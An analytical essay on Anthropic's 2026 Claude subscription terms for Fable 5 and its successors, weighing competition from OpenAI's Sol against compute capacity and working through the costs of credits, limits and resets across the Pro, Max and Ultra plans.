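On July 18, Willison argued that Sol, and perhaps K3 to a lesser extent, had "made untenable" Anthropic's plan to move Fable 5 out of its subscriptions. He thought subscribers would have had little reason to pay Max prices for a subscription without the company's strongest model. The Decoder also wrote that the reversal was probably related to competition, citing Sol's price and pressure from Chinese models on everything below the top tier.

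The argument holds even if Sol is no better than Fable 5, because without Fable 5 the Max plan's strongest model would have been Opus 4.8 (Opus 5 did not exist yet). Opus 4.8 would then have had to compete with the best model in a ChatGPT subscription. Before July 9 that was GPT-5.5, and the two were about level on the Intelligence Index, at 56 and 55. After July 9 it was Sol, which led Opus 4.8 by three points on that index and by more than seven on the Coding Agent Index. The Decoder had made the same point about the second extension, writing that Anthropic could not compete with Opus 4.8 alone while cheaper models such as GLM 5.2 and Grok 4.5 were also gaining ground.

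The change was less sudden for programmers. GPT-5.5 in Codex already scored 76 on the coding index, about four points above Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and one below Fable 5. Opus 4.8 still beat Sol on SWE-bench Pro, so subscribers who chose Claude for that kind of work had less reason to leave than one would conclude from the average scores.

Fable 5's removal from Pro is a bigger problem for the argument that competition made it untenable to sell a subscription without the best model. ChatGPT Plus included Sol, so Pro subscribers had an obvious rival plan to move to. Perhaps Anthropic cared more about losing subscribers who paid five or ten times as much, or expected the $100 credit to hold Pro subscribers for a while. Both explanations are plausible, but they support only the narrower claim that competition may have made Anthropic defend its expensive plans without forcing it to match what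 OpenAI offered on cheaper ones.

### The case for capacity

MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported on June 9, a month before Sol's general release, that Anthropic aimed to return Fable 5 to the plans. The Decoder's statement that Anthropic "originally planned to pull Fable from subscription plans entirely" omits this aim. The July 20 rules reversed the removal, but they also carried out part of the longer-term aim.

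Reece agreed with Willison that Anthropic should keep the model permanently, but thought that doing so would make the company's claim that it couldn't support Fable 5 in subscriptions "look like a lie". Anthropic had claimed only that it lacked the capacity at the time, which could be true if it had since obtained more chips. The 50 percent cap and the exclusion of Pro are also what one would expect if it still had too few.

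The June statement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because it gave no date or threshold. Anthropic could have left subscribers on usage credits for a year and still kept its word to bring the model back "when capacity allows." A competitor could have been the reason it brought the model back sooner.

### The order of events

Competition could have influenced the first extension even though Anthropic announced it on July 7, two days before Sol's general release, because people already expected Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) had promised on June 26 that the model would be generally available within weeks, and the article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* listed the same $5 and $30 prices when only government-approved partners had access. People on X spent the weekend before the extension talking up the new models, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent*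 (2026).

Axios reported that OpenAI then announced a July 9 release date late on July 7. Sharma's report of Anthropic's extension appeared at 11:12 p.m. Eastern time the same night. It is unclear which company acted first, and Anthropic may well have known roughly what was coming, so the first extension fits either explanation.

Anthropic set the July 7 cut-off on June 30, four days after Sol's preview, when it already knew the model's price and approximate timing. The prospect of a rival alone was evidently not enough to change its plan to move subscribers to credits.

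The second extension came three days after Sol's release, when subscribers could try both models and OpenAI was loosening its limits. Willison called the extension one of the consequences of Sol. The timing fits that explanation, but Anthropic extended the offer by only a week and still intended to move every plan to credits afterwards.

Between July 12 and July 17, Anthropic gave up that intention for Max and Team Premium. During those days, subscribers had more time with Sol, and K3 came out. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported K3's release at 9:10 p.m. Eastern time on July 16, which left Anthropic about a day to react. Anthropic is unlikely to have worked out new terms for four plans, with a credit scheme and its eligibility rules, that quickly. K3 may have confirmed a decision that Anthropic had nearly made, but Sol is a much more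 likely cause.

No new chips are publicly known to have arrived in those five days, and the SpaceX capacity had apparently reached its full contracted level around July 1. This is modest evidence that competition explains the timing, but Anthropic does not announce every delivery and may just have finished measuring two weeks of demand.

### How both explanations can be true

Competition can change what a company does with the same number of chips. Let m be what Anthropic earns each month from a Max subscriber before the cost of Fable 5, c the monthly cost of including the model, and p the share of subscribers who would cancel without it. If Anthropic includes Fable 5, it earns m − c per subscriber. If it removes the model, it earns (1 − p) × m. Leaving aside sales of usage credits, including the model pays when

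p > c / m

As an invented example, suppose m is $40 and c is $10. Anthropic should include Fable 5 if more than 25 percent of subscribers would otherwise cancel. If new chips cut c to $6, the threshold falls to 15 percent. If a rival raises p from 10 to 30 percent, inclusion pays even if c stays at $10. When chips are scarce, c also includes what Anthropic could have earned by using them for API customers or training.

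The formula may also explain why Anthropic treated Max and Pro differently. People who pay $100 or more a month probably care more about having the strongest model, so p may be higher for them. Many Pro subscribers might have been content with Opus 4.8.

Most likely, Sol prompted Anthropic to act in mid-July and limited capacity kept the offer small. Willison's "untenable" is too strong, since Anthropic went on to sell Pro without included Fable use. But capacity alone doesn't explain why the company changed its mind in those five days.

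### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Cancellation figures by plan would be the most useful evidence for testing the competition argument. If more Max subscribers canceled after July 9 than in the week before, by a wide margin, and Pro subscribers did not, competition would explain both the timing and the different treatment of the two plans. If cancellations barely changed, Anthropic would have had less reason to worry about Sol, although it might have acted on a forecast of cancellations.

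Anthropic's account would be supported if records of chip use at peak hours showed a large block of new capacity between July 12 and July 17, or a sharp drop in the load from Fable 5. The dates of its short-term computing contracts matter too, because if Anthropic signed expensive ones after July 9 specifically to keep Fable 5 in the Max plan, the extra capacity would itself have been a response to competition.

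## The July rules under Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic wrote the July 20 rules for Fable 5 alone, but has since applied them to Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 without changing the split between plans. The value of included access has changed much more, starting four days after the rules took effect, when Anthropic released a cheaper model that was almost as good as Fable 5.

### Opus 5

Claude Opus 5 came out on July 24 at half the price of Fable 5. Like Opus 4.8, it cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* called it the new default on Max and "the strongest model on Claude Pro". Pro subscribers could still pay for Fable 5 with credits, so the second description is true only if "on Claude Pro" means covered by the monthly fee.

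Opus 5 nearly matched Fable 5 at about half the cost on CursorBench 3.2, a programming test from the AI code editor company Cursor. At their best, Opus 5 scored 70 percent at $8.23 a task and Fable 5 scored 70.5 percent at $17.32, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Cursor's *Claude Opus 5 now available!* put Opus 5 slightly ahead at default effort, with 66.7 percent to Fable 5's 66.5.

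If the score is roughly the share of tasks a model completes, 100 tasks cost $909 more on Fable 5 and yield about half a task more. Even a customer who wants Fable 5 for difficult work should then try Opus 5 first. Running every task on Opus 5 and repeating the failed 30 percent on Fable 5 costs about $13.43 a task on average, still well below $17.32. (This assumes that the customer can tell when Opus 5 has failed, and that the failed tasks cost no more than the others.)

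Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on some other tests. Willison (2026) noted on release day that Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best result on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at just over a third of the cost.

Opus 5 made up for much of what Pro subscribers lost on July 20. Their $20 monthly fee covered it, while one CursorBench-sized task on Fable 5 would have used $17.32 in credits, nearly another month's fee. The July credit would have paid for five such tasks.

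Max subscribers still had their Fable share but now had less reason to use it. Suppose the subscription meter follows API prices, so that a typical job takes one unit of a 100-unit weekly limit on Opus 5 and 2.1 units on Fable 5. A subscriber who spends the full Fable share gets 23 Fable jobs and 50 Opus jobs, compared with 100 Opus jobs for someone who uses only Opus 5, provided no separate Opus limit applies. Giving up 27 jobs a week might have been worthwhile when the alternative was Opus 4.8. With Opus 5 available, it made sense mainly for work on which the subscriber had seen Fable 5 do better.

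The safeguards were also a reason to choose Opus 5. Anthropic expected Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's, which mattered to programmers whose debugging kept triggering the Fable 5 classifiers. Anthropic also began using Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8 to answer biology requests that Fable 5 blocked. A biologist who selected Fable 5 could therefore expect many of the answers to come from Opus 5, which they could have chosen directly.

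### Fable 5's share of business spending

By late August, companies were spending far less on Fable 5 than Anthropic's talk of high demand in July might suggest. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, Financial Times, 2026) reported that Fable 5 had levelled off at about 11 percent of spending on Anthropic's tools, based on data the payments group Ramp collects from 70,000 companies. Opus 5 had overtaken Fable 5 within about a month of its release.

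Analysts and investors told the Financial Times that the main reasons were that Fable 5 was expensive and older models could do most business work. Miles Clements of the investment firm Accel, which has put nearly $1 billion into Anthropic, thought few customers needed the most advanced models. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, also blamed data retention rules. Anthropic stores Fable prompts and answers for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and some companies won't accept that. Opus 5 had no such requirement. Gizmodo, in its summary of the report, added that early users had found the safeguards so sensitive that the model was nearly unusable.

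In July, according to Android Authority, the company had attributed the phased launch to unexpectedly high demand. Both accounts can be true because they concern different customers paying in different ways. Ramp's data shows what companies spent. A Max subscriber who used the whole Fable share every week would have added nothing to Fable's total, because the money went to a subscription.

Flat fees also encourage much heavier use. In *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) called such plans highly subsidised and linked to a June analysis by their firm, SemiAnalysis, which found that a $200 Claude plan could consume $8,000 worth of tokens. A subscriber who used all of that would pay 2.5 cents per dollar of tokens. Plenty of people will use Fable 5 at that price but not at $10 and $50 per million tokens. By the article's rough estimate, subscriptions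 brought in only about 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but they could still reduce its margins considerably.

Anthropic's annualised revenue in July was $65 billion. If all its customers had divided their spending as Ramp's did, Fable 5's 11% share would have been worth about $7 billion a year. Ramp's companies may not be typical, so this figure is only a rough guide to scale.

The August figures make it harder to attribute Pro's continued exclusion to heavy demand for Fable. Business customers had moved much of their work to a cheaper model, yet Anthropic did not restore Pro's included access. Anthropic may still have been short of chips, because Opus 5 needs them too and subscribers may have kept using Fable heavily. Or it may have found that most Pro subscribers were content with Opus 5, and so had little to gain from giving them Fable.

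### Fable 5.1 and cheaper re-reading

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and kept the same division between plans. Max subscribers and people on premium seats could use it within their existing 50 percent Fable share, which covers all Fable models together. Pro and Team Standard subscribers had to use credits from the start, and Anthropic confirmed that Fable 5.1 came with no equivalent of the one-time July credit.

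The base token prices stayed at $10 and $50. But Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut the price of cache reads, in which the model reuses text it has already processed, by 75 percent. The price fell from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimated that typical work would cost 25 percent less than on Fable 5 and presented the cut as a response to customers' complaints about price. 9to5Mac quoted a saving of up to about 45 percent for work in which the model acts on its own for long periods.

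The estimates look realistic. The cached coding session that cost $2.90 on Fable 5 costs about $2.23 on Fable 5.1, a saving of 23 percent. Re-reading made up two thirds of the cost in paddo's Fable 5 logs, so the same work would cost about half as much on Fable 5.1. A short question in a new conversation involves no re-reading, so it costs the same as before.

The price cut applied "wherever usage is billed by token". Usage credits follow API prices, so the cut should have helped Pro and Team Standard subscribers directly. Those who still had some of the July credit could get more use out of it for just over two weeks, until it expired on September 17. Subscription prices did not fall. Max subscribers would have gained more included use only if Anthropic had also made Fable 5.1 use up the weekly limit more slowly.

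### Ultra, the renamed upper Max tier

At the end of October, Anthropic renamed the two Max tiers, calling the $100 tier Max and the $200 tier Ultra. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that prices and weekly allowances stayed the same and that most existing subscribers didn't have to do anything.

Ultra therefore kept the upper Max tier's allowance under the July rules, which let subscribers use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable. It also removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts, though newer accounts could remain subject to it at first. A verified Ultra subscriber can use the whole week's Fable share in one long session, while a subscriber on the $100 plan still has to spread it over several sessions because of the five-hour limit.

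The plan descriptions also made the weekly allowances easier to compare. According to Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*, Max allows five times Pro's weekly use and Ultra ten times. Ultra therefore gives twice as much weekly Fable use as Max for twice the price. This is a better ratio than Anthropic's 2025 estimates for the two tiers implied. An Ultra subscriber's Fable share alone equals a Max subscriber's entire weekly allowance.

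### Fable 5.2 and its lower price

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20 percent less than before. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic also promised output up to 30 percent faster than Fable 5.1's and an optional fast mode at twice the token price. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) described the model as available to "all eligible users", which again does not distinguish between paying for it separately and having it included in the plan.

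The table applies each model's prices to the cached session that cost $2.90 on Fable 5, again leaving out the extra cost of storing text.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Input / output price | Cache reads | Cached session | Launch benefit for Pro and Team Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 9 | $10 / $50 | $1.00 | $2.90 | Included at first; $100 credit in July |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | $10 / $50 | $0.25 | $2.23 | None |
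| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | $8 / $40 | $0.20 | $1.78 | One included week and one reset |

In five months, the session became 39 percent cheaper on Fable for anyone paying with credits. The same session costs about $1.45 on Opus 5, so Fable went from costing twice as much as Opus 5 to costing less than 25 percent more.

By then, however, Anthropic also had a newer Opus. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* advertised the model as matching Fable 5.1 on most work and costing 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. If that saving applied to this session, Opus 5.5 would cost about 87 cents, and Fable would again be about twice as expensive.

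Opus 5.5 had overtaken Fable 5.1 on most of the tests that Anthropic published, including FrontierCode 2.0, where it scored 45.5 percent against 32.4. Fable 5.2 retook the lead on FrontierCode 2.0 with 49.1 percent. It led Opus 5.5 by much more on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, where it scored 41.3 percent against 21.3. Anthropic still recommended starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. Pro subscribers had little reason to buy Fable credits for such work, but they had a better reason than in October to buy them for a long and difficult technical project.

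### The November launch offers

For the first time in 16 weeks, Pro and Team Standard subscribers could use Fable without paying extra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote* ("launch offers") gave them all Fable models for one week, up to half of their weekly limit, plus one Fable limit reset. Plans that already included Fable got only resets, and the number depended on how long the customer had been subscribed:

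- less than six months: one reset;
- six to 12 months: two resets;
- more than 12 months: three resets.

Accounts had to have paid billing in place before 10 a.m. Pacific time on November 9 to receive resets. Anthropic measured subscription length from the first paid invoice, even for people who had cancelled and returned. On Team plans it used the organisation's first invoice, so a recent hire with a premium seat at a long-standing customer could get three resets if they had joined before the deadline. Premium seats on the older Enterprise contracts also qualified, but standard Enterprise seats again got nothing.

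A Fable reset restores only the part of the weekly limit used on Fable models. Anthropic's example is a subscriber who has used 80 percent of the weekly limit, 50 points of it on Fable and 30 on other models. The reset lowers the total to 30 percent, so the subscriber has 70 percent of the limit left and can use up to 50 points of that on Fable again. If the account has a five-hour allowance, the reset also refills all of it, including the part used on other models.

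The subscriber can get more than a normal week's use, even though the limits don't rise. In the example, the subscriber uses 80 points before the reset and 70 after it, for a total of 150.

Subscribers choose when to use a reset. The only weekly use it restores is what went to Fable, so someone who has used 70 points on other models and 30 on Fable gets back 30, and someone who has reached the weekly limit without using Fable gets back none. The best time is after using up the full Fable share, with enough of the week left to use it again. Pro subscribers had to do this during the included week, because afterwards they had no Fable share to restore. Cancelling or downgrading forfeits any unused resets.

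How generous the offers were depends on what they are compared with. The next table measures the extra Fable use in weekly Pro allowances, assuming the subscriber gets the full share from every reset.

| Plan | Extra Fable use | Extra use per $20 of monthly price |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 1 | 1 |
| Max, one / two / three resets | 2.5 / 5 / 7.5 | 0.5 / 1 / 1.5 |
| Ultra, one / two / three resets | 5 / 10 / 15 | 0.5 / 1 / 1.5 |

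Pro subscribers got more for their money than new Max subscribers, but less than those who had paid for over a year. Of the three groups, only Pro subscribers lost their included access when the offer ended.

Companies were already using resets to compete by then. In October, Megalaa and colleagues argued that OpenAI's generous resets had contributed to a surge in the use of Codex and had forced Anthropic to back away from planned cuts to its subscriptions. A reset is also less risky than a higher limit for a company short of chips, since it doesn't commit the company to serving the extra use every week.

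### The terms at the start of December

By the end of November, the July 20 split between Pro and Max was fully back in place. Anthropic listed "Fable, paid with usage credits" among Pro's features and promised Max subscribers that they could use Fable for up to half of their weekly limit. The same terms applied to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which all remained available.

Falling token prices made credits more attractive to Pro subscribers. The $80 a month difference between Pro and Max bought 27 cached sessions on Fable 5 in July and 44 on Fable 5.2 in November. But Anthropic had also added monthly API credits to the more expensive plans, $100 on Max and $200 on Ultra, for building software on the Claude Platform. A developer who would have spent that much on the API anyway recovers the full price of the subscription. The new credits don't help people who use Claude only through its apps, so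 they still have to decide whether the included Fable share is worth another $80 a month.
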